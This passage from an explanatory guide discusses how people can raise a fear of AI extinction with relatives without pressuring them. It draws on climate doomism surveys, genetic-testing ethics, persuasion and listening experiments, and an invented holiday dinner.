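| Friends | Spends more time with people who share the fear | Tells a partner to stop seeing people who don't |
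| Reading | Recommends a book | Demands that others read it, and forbids the critics |
| Children | Answers their questions | Frightens them to win over the other parent |
| The relationship | Admits to feeling alone with the fear | Threatens to leave, or to withhold affection, unless the other person agrees |

Threatening to end a relationship unless the other person agrees is coercive, but wanting to end it is not, and the anonymous poster was free to leave a partner for any reason. Crying is not coercive either, even if it makes the listener feel guilty. Following someone into another room to finish an argument is very common, so a single incident means little compared with a pattern that has gone on for weeks.

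A question that seems fair can also be a form of pressure. The critic who wrote about heaven and hell describes a routine that starts with asking someone for their p(doom). The questioner laughs if the answer is close to zero, but if it is 5%, asks what gives them the right to gamble with everyone's life. A relative questioned this way could decline to give a number and see whether the questioner still wants to talk.

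Threats, violence or control over a partner's money are reasons to contact a domestic abuse service, whatever anyone in the house believes about AI. In milder cases, a relative can make a small, specific request, such as no talk of AI at Sunday lunch for a month. Someone who is convinced but not coercive may hate the idea, forget once or twice and apologise, while a coercive person is more likely to refuse outright, or to agree and then punish everyone for it during the rest of the week.

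## What does climate doomism show about talk of catastrophe?

Climate campaigners have argued for years about whether telling people that disaster is certain does harm. Families who talk about AI extinction face a similar question, because "I'm worried about this" and "we're all finished" are very different claims. The evidence here, none of which is about AI, comes from surveys, experiments and interviews about the climate, and from one writer's account of what he nearly told his parents.

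### Worry, pessimism and doomism

Climate doomism is the belief that nobody can prevent catastrophe any more, so action is pointless. Someone who worries about the climate thinks the danger is serious, and a pessimist also expects governments to do too little about it, but neither has to believe that action is pointless.

Pessimism about climate change is common, but doomism seems to be rare. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports a Pew poll of 3,524 Americans in which 62% thought countries would fail to avoid the worst effects. Yet YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful* reports that only 9% of Americans thought it was already too late to avoid them. In *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?*, Ross surveyed 1,431 Canadians in 2025 and found that 11% to 12% believed climate action no longer mattered.

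Older people can be fatalistic too. *Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people* sorted people aged 50 and over in England into five groups. About 11% accepted the risk but were fatalistic about it, and about 6% dismissed it. An English parent of that age is therefore nearly twice as likely to be fatalistic about climate change as to dismiss it.

Canadians in Ross's study guessed that 42% of their fellow Canadians were doomers, well over three times the true figure. Doomism was more common among heavy users of social media, and up to 37% of people on Bluesky called themselves doomers. Someone who reads about AI mainly on forums where most people expect catastrophe could easily misjudge what everyone else thinks.

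### The quarrel over hope

In *Action on climate change faces new threat*, Michael Mann, a climate scientist, and Peter Hotez, who runs a school of tropical medicine, argue that doomism helps the fossil fuel industry by persuading would-be campaigners that there is no point and by turning other campaigners against climate scientists. Doomers online accuse Mann of peddling false hope, or "hopium", so he has a personal stake in the dispute. The article quotes abusive posts but gives no figures for how many campaigners have given up.

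*I have no future* (2025), an article in *Environmental Sociology*, adds that doomism harms mental health. It recommends telling doomers that limiting warming would still save a great deal, and that more people support climate action than most of us realise.

Jem Bendell, a professor who writes about collapse, believes modern societies have already begun to break down. In *Talking with relatives about societal collapse*, he says hope can be a way of wishing something were not so. He wants people to face the loss, grieve, and then decide what matters to them. For him, that is mainly truth, love and courage. He also thinks expecting collapse has brought him closer to his family.

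The two sides disagree less than their insults suggest. Bendell accepts the doomist view that people can't avoid collapse, but he thinks they can prepare for it and make it less bad. Mann and Hotez apply the term "soft doomism" to scientists who want more action, including James Hansen, who made some of the first accurate predictions of global warming. Hansen says the world can no longer meet the target of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Mann and Hotez say that rapid emissions cuts this decade could still meet it, although Léger-Goodes and colleagues cite a 2021 international report in which every scenario reached 1.5°C by 2040. Even if Hansen is right about the target, it isn't too late to act, because 2°C of warming would do more damage than 1.6°C.

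Mann and Hotez make a better criticism of Hansen when they say he mixes up a claim about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide with a prediction that governments won't cut emissions. Someone could accept the claim about the climate and still think it was up to voters whether governments cut emissions.

In *Young people feel like they have no future due to climate change*, Ritchie objects particularly to how some adults talk to the young. She criticizes a campaigner who told schoolchildren to ask what they would do "if" they grew up. She says telling children they have no future is cruel, wrong and ineffective, and she would rather tell them what people can still do.

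### What 10,000 young people said

Ritchie was writing about the best-known survey on the subject, *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021). It covered 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, with 1,000 each from Australia, Brazil, Finland, France, India, Nigeria, the Philippines, Portugal, the UK and the US.

| What they said about climate change | Share |
|---|---|
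| It makes them think humanity is doomed | 56% |
| Their feelings about it harm their daily life | More than 45% |
| Other people have ignored or dismissed them when they tried to talk about it | 39% of everyone, or 48% of those who talk about it |

The share of respondents who thought humanity was doomed ranged from 42% in Nigeria to 74% in India. Across the whole sample, 19% never talked to anyone about the climate.

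These results do not show that most young people are doomists. Respondents could answer only "yes", "no" or "prefer not to say", and "humanity is doomed" was on a list of seven thoughts, all of them negative. Hickman and colleagues accept that yes-or-no questions can encourage people to agree. Ritchie points out that "doomed" is vague, and that some people may have ticked it because they found climate change quite worrying. She still believes many respondents meant it, judging by the frightened emails she gets. Asking whether it is too late to act might have produced a much lower figure, as it did in YouGov's and Ross's surveys, though those covered adults of all ages.

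The sample also has limits. The polling company Kantar recruited from people who had signed up to answer online surveys for points. The researchers set quotas for age, gender and region and then weighted the answers, but this can't make up for missing everyone without internet access. In some countries, people also had to know English to take part. The survey included 1,000 people from each country, so Finland counts as much as India in the overall figures, and those figures are not averages for the world's young people.

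The invitation didn't mention the climate, so people worried about it should not have been especially likely to volunteer. But only 10,000 of the 15,543 people who started the survey completed it, and some may have left because the subject didn't interest them. The campaign group Avaaz paid for the survey and arranged the data collection, but took no part in the analysis. The survey did not measure mental health, and people who reported harm to their daily life might have meant anything from an occasional bad evening to weeks off work.

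### When nobody wants to hear it

Hickman and colleagues did not ask who had ignored or dismissed the young people, so it might have been a father, a classmate or a stranger online. The survey also cannot show whether the dismissal made anyone feel worse.

Interviews give a fuller picture of what dismissal is like. For *‘Taking the green pill’*, Morgan, Gregory and Williams (2026) interviewed ten adults who were very distressed about the climate. One, Jeff, wanted to talk about nothing else, while his friends wanted to talk about their children and dogs. He began to withdraw and became lonelier. Others said people thought they were crazy or cared too much. Some of this was a response to how they behaved, since one woman admitted that she sometimes wanted to scream in people's faces. The researchers recruited partly through activist groups such as Greenpeace and Extinction Rebellion, so the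 participants were unusually committed.

They felt better among others who shared their fear and didn't think them crazy, although some then felt guilty for doing less than other members. Therapists who told them to take a break or stop thinking about the climate did not help. Several believed that feeling better would mean they had stopped caring. One said that accepting the situation would be "almost like we've lost the game".

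"Try not to think about it" can therefore sound to such a person like advice to become selfish. A relative might do better to question the idea that caring requires suffering. Morgan and colleagues cite research in which people who were at least a little distressed about the climate did more about it than people who weren't, but very distressed people did no more than moderately distressed people.

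### Does believing it is too late stop people acting?

Neither side of the quarrel has good evidence for its main claim. The best recent study of doomism and distress is *Disentangling Climate Worry and Psychological Distress* (Helminen, Jokela and Elovainio, 2026), in which Finnish researchers analysed a British survey of 34,318 people. The participants answered questions in 2018–20, and most had also answered them in 2012–14. They rated how much they agreed that "it's too late to do anything" about climate change, and reported symptoms such as lost sleep.

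People who agreed were very slightly more distressed in both periods (standardised coefficients of 0.05 and 0.06, where 0 means no link). Over the years between the surveys, climate beliefs explained less than 0.1% of the differences in any later symptom. The strongest link ran from symptom to belief. People who felt worthless in the first survey were a little more likely to think, by the second, that it was too late. People who already thought so in the first survey felt slightly less under strain in the second. Perhaps some had stopped worrying about something they believed they couldn't change, or had never cared much about it.

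The researchers asked only two rounds of questions, so they could not separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people, such as a gloomy temperament. The study therefore can't show that feeling worthless causes fatalism. But if a relative suddenly declares that everything is pointless, the study is a reason to ask how they have been feeling in general, as well as what they have been reading.

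Helminen and colleagues did not measure action. University at Buffalo's *Study links climate anxiety to social media use* (2025) describes a survey of 1,400 Americans in which people who expected climate change to break down society were more likely to support radical action, such as sabotage or threatening company bosses, while people who were only distressed were not. This complicates the idea that doomers are passive. But approving of sabotage in a questionnaire is much easier than campaigning, and someone can expect society to break down without thinking it is too late to prevent that. The researchers questioned everyone only once, so they can't tell whether the belief led to the support.

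Experiments can show cause and effect, but the largest one tested frightening news rather than the claim that it is too late. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* reports an experiment that randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 exercises or to a comparison group that read a passage of literature. One exercise, which used "doom and gloom" messages about the effects of climate change, made people 12.1% more willing to share climate information on social media, the biggest increase of any exercise. It also seemed to reduce the effort they put into a tedious number-spotting task, in which every completed page paid for a real tree. The exercises that reduced tree planting were also the longest, so people may have run out of patience.

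The gloomy messages seemed to reduce support for climate policies among people who already doubted climate change. Similarly, if a sister who half believes a frightening article about AI forwards it to a sceptical uncle, it might make him more sceptical.

Positive messages may do more to get people to act together, according to an experiment with 31,324 Americans and 17 kinds of message reported in The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). But Kube, Huhn and Menzel (2025), in *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, found that people who took in good news about the climate more readily than bad reported doing less for the environment four weeks later. The researchers' brief attempts to change this bias failed, so they could not test whether it caused the difference.

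Climate action and distress about the climate can also increase together. *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people’s collective environmental action* found that young people's environmental action was associated with more hope, stronger social connections and better wellbeing after six months. Over the same period, their distress about the climate increased while their general distress fell. A parent whose daughter becomes more upset about the climate after joining a campaign could wrongly conclude that the campaign is bad for her.

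Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025) registered a more direct test in *Climate Doom and Policy Support*. Their experiment gives Americans information about climate impacts, with or without forecasts of economic and population growth, and is due to end in January 2027.

In July 2025 David Suzuki, a widely trusted Canadian environmentalist, said the fight against climate change was lost. About 18% of Canadians remembered the headline, according to Ross, and 54% of those had discussed it with people around them. They most often reacted with frustration, helplessness and anxiety. Nobody has yet established whether they then did less about the climate.

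### The letter Bendell didn't send

In 2019 Extinction Rebellion's protests were on British television, and Bendell's parents, then in their mid-70s, began talking with him about how bad things might get. In a draft letter to them, he wrote that there was "crying to come" but no immediate danger, and that he expected shortages, very high prices, unrest and wars.

The letter's practical advice was bleak. He suggested growing food, but admitted this gets harder with age. He thought communal living would help, but knew they wouldn't like the idea. He wondered about keeping strong painkillers in case they faced a painful death. His father had told him to give people some hope, and he replied that he had found he didn't need hope.

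He never sent it. As he remembers it, he didn't want to suggest responses his parents couldn't easily manage, because they might just feel bad and then push the subject away. He also turned down television appearances because he didn't want people who lived alone to learn that they were vulnerable with nobody to talk to. He set up a family WhatsApp group instead.

The subject still came up now and then, and Bendell's father began to follow climate news more closely. The two grew closer in his father's last years. Bendell thinks his own grief about the world made him a better son, and that the news might have made his father more open, but he never asked his father about it. Fathers and sons also grow closer for other reasons, including old age and a terminal diagnosis. His story does show that a parent can learn about a frightening belief over several years rather than in one conversation.

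Bendell later wrote advice for others in his position. He based it on his own experience and on conversations with people who mostly share his views, and nobody has tested it.

| Bendell's advice about collapse | Would it suit AI extinction? |
|---|---|
| Don't try to convince anyone quickly. Explain what you think and how your life is changing, and suggest that they look into it for themselves. | Yes, though some relatives will not want to look into it. |
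| Tell them that grief, fear and confusion are normal, and that many people find a way to live beyond despair. | Yes, if they are already upset. |
| If they panic, reassure them that collapse probably won't be sudden or total, so there is time to decide what to do. | No. Extinction is total, and could be sudden. |
| Advise them not to rush into action, and to talk to people who have reached similar conclusions. | Partly. They should also talk to people who disagree. |
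| Remember that people can respond in many ways, such as changing jobs, campaigning, moving house or making amends. | Partly. Moving house would not protect anyone. |

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A daughter worried about the climate can point to a flooded road or a hot February. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, reports that 46% of Americans said in April 2026 that they had personally felt the effects of global warming. It also cites six studies in which between 90% and 100% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing it. A daughter worried about AI extinction has no similar events to point to, and if her father looks up the experts, he will find that they disagree. He can therefore doubt the danger without rejecting settled science, and she has less reason to treat his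 doubt as denial.

Even with visible damage and scientific agreement, 69% of Americans in the same survey said they rarely or never discussed global warming with family and friends. When relatives respond to a fear of AI with silence, some of that silence may be the ordinary reaction to any large, gloomy subject.

The usual answer to climate doomism, that there is nearly always something left to save because warming gets worse gradually, doesn't work for AI extinction either. Extinction has no milder version, and nobody would be left to limit the damage. A relative also can't copy Ritchie and tell a frightened person that the prediction is wrong, because nobody knows that it is.

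But nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so "it's too late" can only mean that people will fail to stop it or make it safe. As with Hansen's claims about the climate, it helps to separate the danger of the technology from the prediction about what people will do. A speaker who says AI will kill everyone by 2030 is making both claims. A listener might agree that a superintelligence would be dangerous but expect governments to step in, and the two could then discuss whether governments will do so instead of arguing about whether the speaker is a doomer.

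The difference between concern and certainty matters even more with AI, because many people who raise the alarm are unsure. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% thinks survival is nine times as likely as catastrophe. If their mother hears only that they expect to die, she will be responding to a belief they don't hold.

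## How can someone raise the fear without imposing it?

A daughter with a p(doom) of 10% can explain the figure carefully and still leave her mother with a fear she never asked for. So the daughter has to decide whether to raise the subject before working out how. Nobody appears to have tested any way of telling relatives about AI extinction risk. The evidence here comes from genetic testing and from experiments on persuasion and listening, mostly between strangers. Some of the advice rests only on judgement.

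### Reasons to speak

Someone on an internet forum asked whether it was wrong to "doom speak" to strangers about AI. Saying they were fine would be a lie, but they wondered about claiming to be only "mildly concerned". Another user asked why they wanted the people around them to care. Warning everyone about AIDS or polluted groundwater helps, the user said, because people can then have safer sex or stop dumping motor oil in the yard. But the user thought AI was more like nuclear war, a problem for the few people who work on it full time, and said that telling a mother-in-law the world is doomed wouldn't help.

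The questioner replied with five reasons. People should have a say before anyone builds something that might rule them. AI researchers know no better than artists what sort of future people want. Politicians pay more attention when voters care, and other countries may trust a democracy more if its public cares about safety. Finally, the questioner got "bummed out" when nobody knew what they were talking about.

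The first four are reasons to tell the public in general rather than a mother-in-law in particular. The last is the only one a friend or relative can help with more than a stranger can, although it sounds the most trivial. It also requires less of the listener, who can understand that someone is frightened and lonely without deciding whether AI is dangerous.

Some relatives have a right to know about the fear. A man who doesn't want a second child because of AI but tells his wife it's about money is deceiving her about a decision that belongs to both of them. He can leave AI out of conversations with a cousin he sees at weddings without deceiving anyone. The case for telling someone is strongest when the fear is already changing their life or they ask about it directly.

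### The right not to know

The case for silence is that the listener did not choose to be burdened with the knowledge, can't choose to forget it and may be unable to do anything useful about it. Doctors and philosophers have debated a similar problem as the "right not to know", often using the example of Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disease that gradually affects movement, thinking and behaviour. Each child of a parent with Huntington's has a 50% chance of inheriting the faulty gene, and a genetic test can show almost for certain whether they have it. As of August 2026, no approved treatment slowed the disease, according to ICER's *Ifezuntrigene Inilparvovec (AMT-130) for Huntington's Disease* (2026).

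Most people at risk don't take the test. Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016), in *22 years of Predictive Testing*, estimated that only 17.4% of people in the UK with a 50% risk took it between 1994 and 2014. Some of the others had no real choice, because they could not easily get to a clinic or did not know a relative had the disease. But many people choose not to take it. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* lists fear of a bad result, worry about the effect on children, and simply deciding not to know as reasons.

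Among people who took the Huntington's test and gave their reasons, 70.5% wanted to reduce uncertainty and 57.7% wanted to plan for the future. A conversation about AI is less useful for both, because the listener won't learn whether AI will kill them or get a date to plan around. People who take the test also have a good chance of relief, since 54.8% of those at 50% risk turned out not to have the faulty gene, but someone who has never worried about AI has no fear to be relieved of.

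Whether people want to know about a threat may depend on what they can do about it. Manufacturing Chemist's *Huntington's breakthrough* (2025) reported hopes that more people would get tested for Huntington's after an early trial suggested that a gene therapy slowed the disease by 75%. By the same reasoning, a brother who likes campaigning has more use for bad news about AI than a grandfather in his last months of life.

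The right not to know usually limits what doctors may do, rather than what family members may do. *The Right Not to Know* (Davies and Savulescu, 2020) gives the example of a father who tells his daughter that he has a genetic disease such as Huntington's, which also tells her about her own risk. He hasn't violated her right, because it applies to people such as her doctor. A father who is afraid of AI can likewise tell his daughter so, because he is telling her about himself. It is less clear what would entitle him to make her listen to the evidence.

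Davies and Savulescu also discuss an example from the philosopher John Stuart Mill. A traveller is about to cross a bridge that you know is unsafe. You may hold him back long enough to warn him, since he presumably doesn't want to fall in the river. If he understands the danger and still wants to cross, you must let him.

Warning a relative about AI differs from warning the traveller at the bridge, though the two may feel alike. The traveller can turn back, but a relative can't avoid AI extinction by staying at home. The traveller also needs to know immediately, while a relative could hear about AI next month. Waiting leaves open the choice of whether to tell them, whereas nobody can undo knowledge, as *Integrating Genetic Information into the Electronic Health Record* points out. Mill's example fits better when the listener is about to take a particular step, such as a niece deciding whether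 to accept a job at an AI company. The second half of his rule applies more widely. Once someone knows about the danger, others should let them choose, as the aunt should with her niece.

Asking permission first can reveal what the listener might have chosen not to hear. If you ask a traveller whether he wants to know if a bridge is safe, he will guess that it isn't. As Davies and Savulescu put it, "the asking does the telling". A son who asks his parents "Do you want to know how likely we all are to die?" has already told them the worst part. A very vague question is no better, because people can't make a real choice to refuse information unless they know roughly what it concerns.

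Raising a fear without imposing it is easier with AI than with medicine, because so many people have already seen the warnings in the news. Most adults who hear "I've been worrying about this AI extinction stuff" learn little that is new, but they know what they would be refusing to discuss. They can then decide whether to find out more, much like someone who knows that Huntington's runs in the family. A relative who says no isn't necessarily in denial. Bortolotti (2012), in *The relative importance of undesirable truths*, argues that people can turn down a genetic test and still direct their own lives.

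### If the fear is unfounded

Someone who thinks AI extinction is a fantasy will think talking about it does only harm. If they are right, an aunt who lies awake over it has lost sleep for nothing, and her letters to politicians have made nobody safer. People who raise the subject should take this possibility seriously, because most of them are unsure themselves. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% accepts that the whole argument could be wrong. That doesn't mean there is a 90% chance the fear is baseless, because people might survive a real danger by dealing with it.

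The warning distresses the aunt as soon as she hears it, whether or not the danger is real. It can benefit the public only if the danger is real and she can help reduce it. *Incidental findings of uncertain significance*, an article about unclear medical test results, argues that information has little relevance when it is both uncertain and impossible to act on.

But people still have personal reasons to speak even if the sceptics are right and AI turns out to be harmless. A wife has good reason to want to know why her husband isn't sleeping. Hearing about his fear may upset her, but she may also be able to help him. So a sceptic could accept "I'm scared and I'm not sleeping" while objecting to "You should be scared too".

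### What campaigners advise

The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* and ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* both recommend listening first, avoiding jargon, admitting uncertainty and suggesting something people can do. Both organisations want more action on AI risk.

| Part of the conversation | Center for AI Safety | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Shared values, such as wanting medicines without unexpected side effects | The listener's own concerns, with comparisons to climate change, bridges and aircraft |
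| Evidence | The speaker's own story, and real incidents such as deepfake fraud | Quotations from AI company chiefs and leading scientists |
| Doubts | Admit that nobody in AI safety has all the answers | Acknowledge the listener's point, then "build a bridge" to the main message |
| Ending | People are working on the problem, and voters can write to their representatives | Policy proposals, next steps and ways to learn more |

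The Center for AI Safety and ControlAI differ most over scripts. The Center for AI Safety warns that people shut down when a speaker treats them as a "potential convert". ControlAI supplies sentences to say, including a reply to sceptics that first expresses understanding of their concern and then quotes the heads of AI companies. An uncle who thinks those companies are hyping their products could reasonably feel that this reply doesn't answer him.

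Both organisations aim to win support, which isn't always what a family needs. The Center for AI Safety describes worries about unemployment or bias as possible "entry points" to the speaker's own subject. That makes sense for a campaigner with ten minutes to talk to a stranger. But a sister who is afraid of losing her job probably wants to talk about her job, and if the speaker responds to every worry by bringing up extinction, she may stop mentioning her worries.

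ControlAI also tells speakers to "appear calm and reasonable". A campaigner can do this at a street stall, but a wife may be able to see that her husband isn't calm. Butler's experiments suggest that hiding his fear would make the conversation harder for both of them.

One forum user goes further and recommends first asking people about subjects they know well, partly because this makes them more receptive to the pitch that follows. The pitch is short, refined on earlier listeners, and avoids the term "AI" so that nobody thinks of science fiction. This might work at a party, but a father who learned that his daughter had used the method on him might wonder whether she had ever been interested in his answers.

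Campaigners are right that a listener needs some hope, but a speaker should check that the hopeful facts are still current. For example, the Center for AI Safety mentions testing by the US AI Safety Institute, but the government dropped "safety" from the institute's name in 2025.

### Before the conversation

Families can use some of this advice without trying to recruit anyone. Nobody has tested the following steps together, and some are supported by much better evidence than others.

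The first step, offered here only as advice, is to decide what you want from the talk, which might be comfort, help with a decision, a letter to a politician or not having to pretend. For political arguments at holiday meals, Fortune (2024) quotes an expert who suggests asking whether the conversation will change anyone's mind, and avoiding the subject if it can't. That is sensible if you want agreement, but your brother doesn't need to change his mind to know why you have been distracted. Telling him at the start that you aren't trying to change his mind helps, because otherwise he may prepare for an argument.

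The next step is to ask permission. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from research on reactance, which *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory* describes as a drive to restore a threatened freedom. Telling someone "You have to read this" can therefore make them less willing to read it.

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 33 studies and found that language that threatened people's freedom provoked more reactance (a correlation of 0.20) and anger (0.21). Angrier people were less persuaded (−0.23), though all these effects are small. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reached broadly similar conclusions from 35 sets of results on health messages, covering 10,658 people, but the results varied a lot.

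Stressing gains rather than losses made no detectable difference to reactance, so a speaker has more reason to avoid giving orders than to make the subject sound cheerful. Neither analysis tested asking permission, but asking leaves people a free choice as long as they can comfortably say no, which is easier in private than in front of other relatives.

The next suggestion, which is also only advice, is to choose a time that leaves the listener an hour or two afterwards to ask questions or do something pleasant. Bedtime, the night before a hospital appointment and any meal with small children at the table are bad times.

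### During the conversation

Someone can raise the fear without imposing it by asking what a relative thinks before explaining their own view. *Attitudes in an interpersonal context* (Itzchakov and DeMarree, 2022) reviews experiments in which people talked about their opinions to someone who paid close attention and did not judge them. The speakers became less defensive, saw more of both sides and held less extreme views than people with an ordinary or distracted listener. They could also feel understood by a listener who did not agree with them.

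Listening well does not seem to make a speaker more persuasive, though. In *Listen for a change*, trained canvassers had ten-minute video conversations about unauthorised immigration with 1,485 people in the US. The researchers randomly varied whether the canvassers listened well and whether they told a story about an undocumented immigrant. The story changed people's attitudes for at least five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and consider the issue more carefully, but the story worked just as well without it.

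Listening doesn't reliably calm people either. In *The effects of listening on speaker and listener*, Moin, Weinstein and colleagues (2024) trained some people to listen well while a partner talked about their strengths of character. The pairs connected better, but the training did not affect their anxiety. So the best reason to listen to a relative is that it helps the relationship.

Counsellors use a more structured method called motivational interviewing with people who are unsure about making a change, such as drinking less. The counsellor asks questions that help clients state their own reasons for changing, then helps them plan the change. *Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing on adult behaviour change* (Frost, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) covers 104 reviews of the method. Of 155 pooled comparisons, 128 relied on evidence of low or very low quality. Only 11 gave moderate-quality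 evidence of a benefit, which was usually small and measured within six months.

These studies were about health behaviour, not beliefs, and a relative who rarely thinks about AI doesn't have mixed feelings about it. The method might suit the frightened person better. If a man says he wants to stop reading about AI at midnight but keeps doing it, his sister could ask what he would gain by stopping and what has helped before.

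When it is your turn, you can give your estimate and your doubts together. You could say, "I think there's maybe a one-in-ten chance of this in my lifetime. That's a guess, and I'm least sure whether AI will keep improving this fast." Preparing the doubts may also affect your own view. Itzchakov and DeMarree describe research in which rehearsing for a conversation made people's attitudes more extreme, made them less extreme or did neither, depending on what they rehearsed.

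Experiments on wording support this kind of openness. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* describes how wording affects whether someone seems to take an opposing view seriously. Phrases such as "I understand" and "you are right" help the most, and hedges such as "perhaps" help a little, while words such as "never", "don't" and "just" make the speaker seem less receptive. Northwestern University also recommends using "because" and "therefore" less, but these words made almost no difference in the newer research, so nobody needs to stop giving reasons.

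In one experiment, 729 people wrote replies to a political opponent, about half of them after brief training in these techniques. Another 2,328 people, who shared the opponent's politics, then read the replies. They rated the trained writers at 3.07 out of 5 on qualities such as trustworthiness and reasonableness, compared with 2.52 for the others, and wrote back more openly to the trained writers. A repeat with 1,787 people produced nearly the same gap in ratings. The ratings measured goodwill towards the writer, not agreement.

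Hedging should still be honest. You can fairly say "perhaps" about a date you are unsure of, but calling yourself "mildly concerned" when you are terrified is a lie. Another forum user, who wrote an explanation of AI risk for friends in 2026, avoids soft and vague wording because it makes a person sound like a liar.

If the listener asks a question, the speaker can answer just that question and then pause. An earlier version of the campaigners' advice, the Center for AI Safety's *How to Talk About AI Safety*, suggests explaining what first interested you and then letting the conversation "breathe". Nobody has tested this approach in conversations about AI. The immigration experiment suggests that a story can persuade, but that story was about a person in difficulty, and extinction by AI has no survivors or victims to describe.

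Raising the fear without imposing it includes accepting disagreement. According to Itzchakov and DeMarree, people whose important views are attacked often defend them and become more extreme. They also describe people shifting their opinions towards those of someone they are about to meet, perhaps to fit in. So a relative may argue and still be thinking about what you said, or may nod only to be polite.

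Finally, someone who has raised the fear can let the subject drop, perhaps telling a relative, "I won't keep bringing this up, but you can ask me about it whenever you like." This follows the second half of Mill's rule and avoids one person pressing while the other retreats. A couple who must still decide about a pension or a child can't drop it completely, but they can agree when to return to it. The listener can end the conversation too. Tracy Hutchinson, a professor of counselling, told Fortune that one of the most important things at a tense holiday meal is "not to take the hook".

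### One dinner, two versions

Both versions of this conversation are invented. Nina is 27 and is having a holiday dinner with her mother and her uncle Rob.

> Rob says his new phone can book restaurants by itself. Nina puts down her fork. "You're just not paying attention," she says. "It's going to kill us all by 2030." Her mother asks if they can talk about something else. "Nobody in this family can face it," says Nina. Rob says people panicked about the millennium bug too. "That's completely different, and you'd know that if you'd read what I sent you. You have to read it." Rob says he doesn't have to do anything, and changes the subject.

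In the second version, Nina waits.

> Rob says that his new phone can book restaurants by itself. Nina asks what else he uses it for. Later, while they are washing up, she says, "I've been worrying about the AI extinction stuff in the news. Can I talk to you about it, or would you rather not tonight?" Rob tells her to go ahead. She asks what he makes of it, and he says it reminds him of the millennium bug. "I can see why," says Nina. "People have been wrong about this sort of thing before. I think there's perhaps a one-in-ten chance that it happens in my lifetime. That's a guess, but it's been keeping me awake. You don't have to agree. I wanted you to know why I've been quiet." Rob says he thinks it's mostly hype, but he's sorry she isn't sleeping. She thanks him and changes the subject.

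| Nina's words at the table | Why they make things worse | What she does at the sink |
|---|---|---|
| "You're just not paying attention" | Rob was talking about restaurants and hears that he is ignorant. | She asks about his phone, and later about his view of AI. |
| "It's going to kill us all by 2030" | She turns a possibility into a prediction, and gives a date that Rob can hold against her in 2031. | She gives a probability and calls it a guess. |
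| "Nobody in this family can face it" | Her mother asked to change the subject, and Nina treats this as cowardice. Nobody can now say no politely. | She asks Rob in private and lets him refuse. |
| "You'd know that if you'd read what I sent you" | She ignores a reasonable comparison and turns it into a complaint about homework. | She grants that earlier warnings have been wrong. |
| "You have to read it" | This is an order. Rob can refuse it without thinking about AI at all. | She tells him he doesn't have to agree. |

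The second version goes better because Nina wanted Rob to know why she had been quiet, and now he does. He is no more worried about AI than at the end of the first. If she had wanted him to write to a politician, she would have to ask him another day. Rob could also have said no at the sink or laughed at her, since good wording can't guarantee that an uncle will be kind.

### Writing instead of speaking

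A letter such as Rosenfeld's gives relatives time to think and lets the writer take out a cruel sentence before sending it. The political opponents in the wording experiment wrote to each other, so its results apply more directly to a letter or long message than to a spoken conversation.

Someone who raises the fear in a letter can't notice that the reader is frightened and stop. They can't correct a misunderstanding until the reader replies, and some readers never do. The reader may also be alone when they read it. Bendell held back a letter to his parents partly because he thought it might only make them feel bad.

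Before sending a letter, the writer can send a short message, such as "I've written down some worries about AI and the future. It's fairly bleak in places. Would you like to read it?" If the relative says yes, the letter should open with what the writer wants from them. Writing probably suits relatives who live far away, or families in which every discussion becomes a quarrel. Speaking seems better for relatives who live alone or are likely to panic. These are judgements, and no experiment appears to have compared the two for sharing frightening news within a family.

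### After a conversation that went badly

There is some evidence that people can recover from a bad start. In another study in *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, 119 pairs of government executives discussed a disagreement over five rounds. Those who used more open language after the first round got better ratings from their partners as potential teammates and for their professional judgement. This is only a correlation, and an agreeable partner might have both encouraged the more open language and given kinder ratings.

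Within each pair, the person who started out less open usually moved towards the other's style, mostly by the second round. The more open person did not become noticeably less open. Either person may therefore be able to improve the tone, although colleagues have less shared history than a mother and daughter.

An apology should name what the speaker did wrong and leave the argument about AI for another time. Nina could tell her mother, "I'm sorry I said nobody in this family could face it. You asked to change the subject, and I should have." Adding "but it's true" would restart the argument.

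She should also correct anything she exaggerated, because her mother may be lying awake over a prediction Nina doesn't believe. She could say, "I told you AI would kill us by 2030. I don't know that. I think it's possible, but I think we'll probably be all right." She should leave out the reassurance if she doesn't believe it. Then she can ask how her mother has been feeling since the dinner, and listen without defending herself.

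Listeners sometimes need to make amends too. Rob might ring a few days later and say, "I brushed you off about the AI thing because I didn't know what to say. Are you sleeping any better?" He can say this without having changed his mind about the millennium bug.
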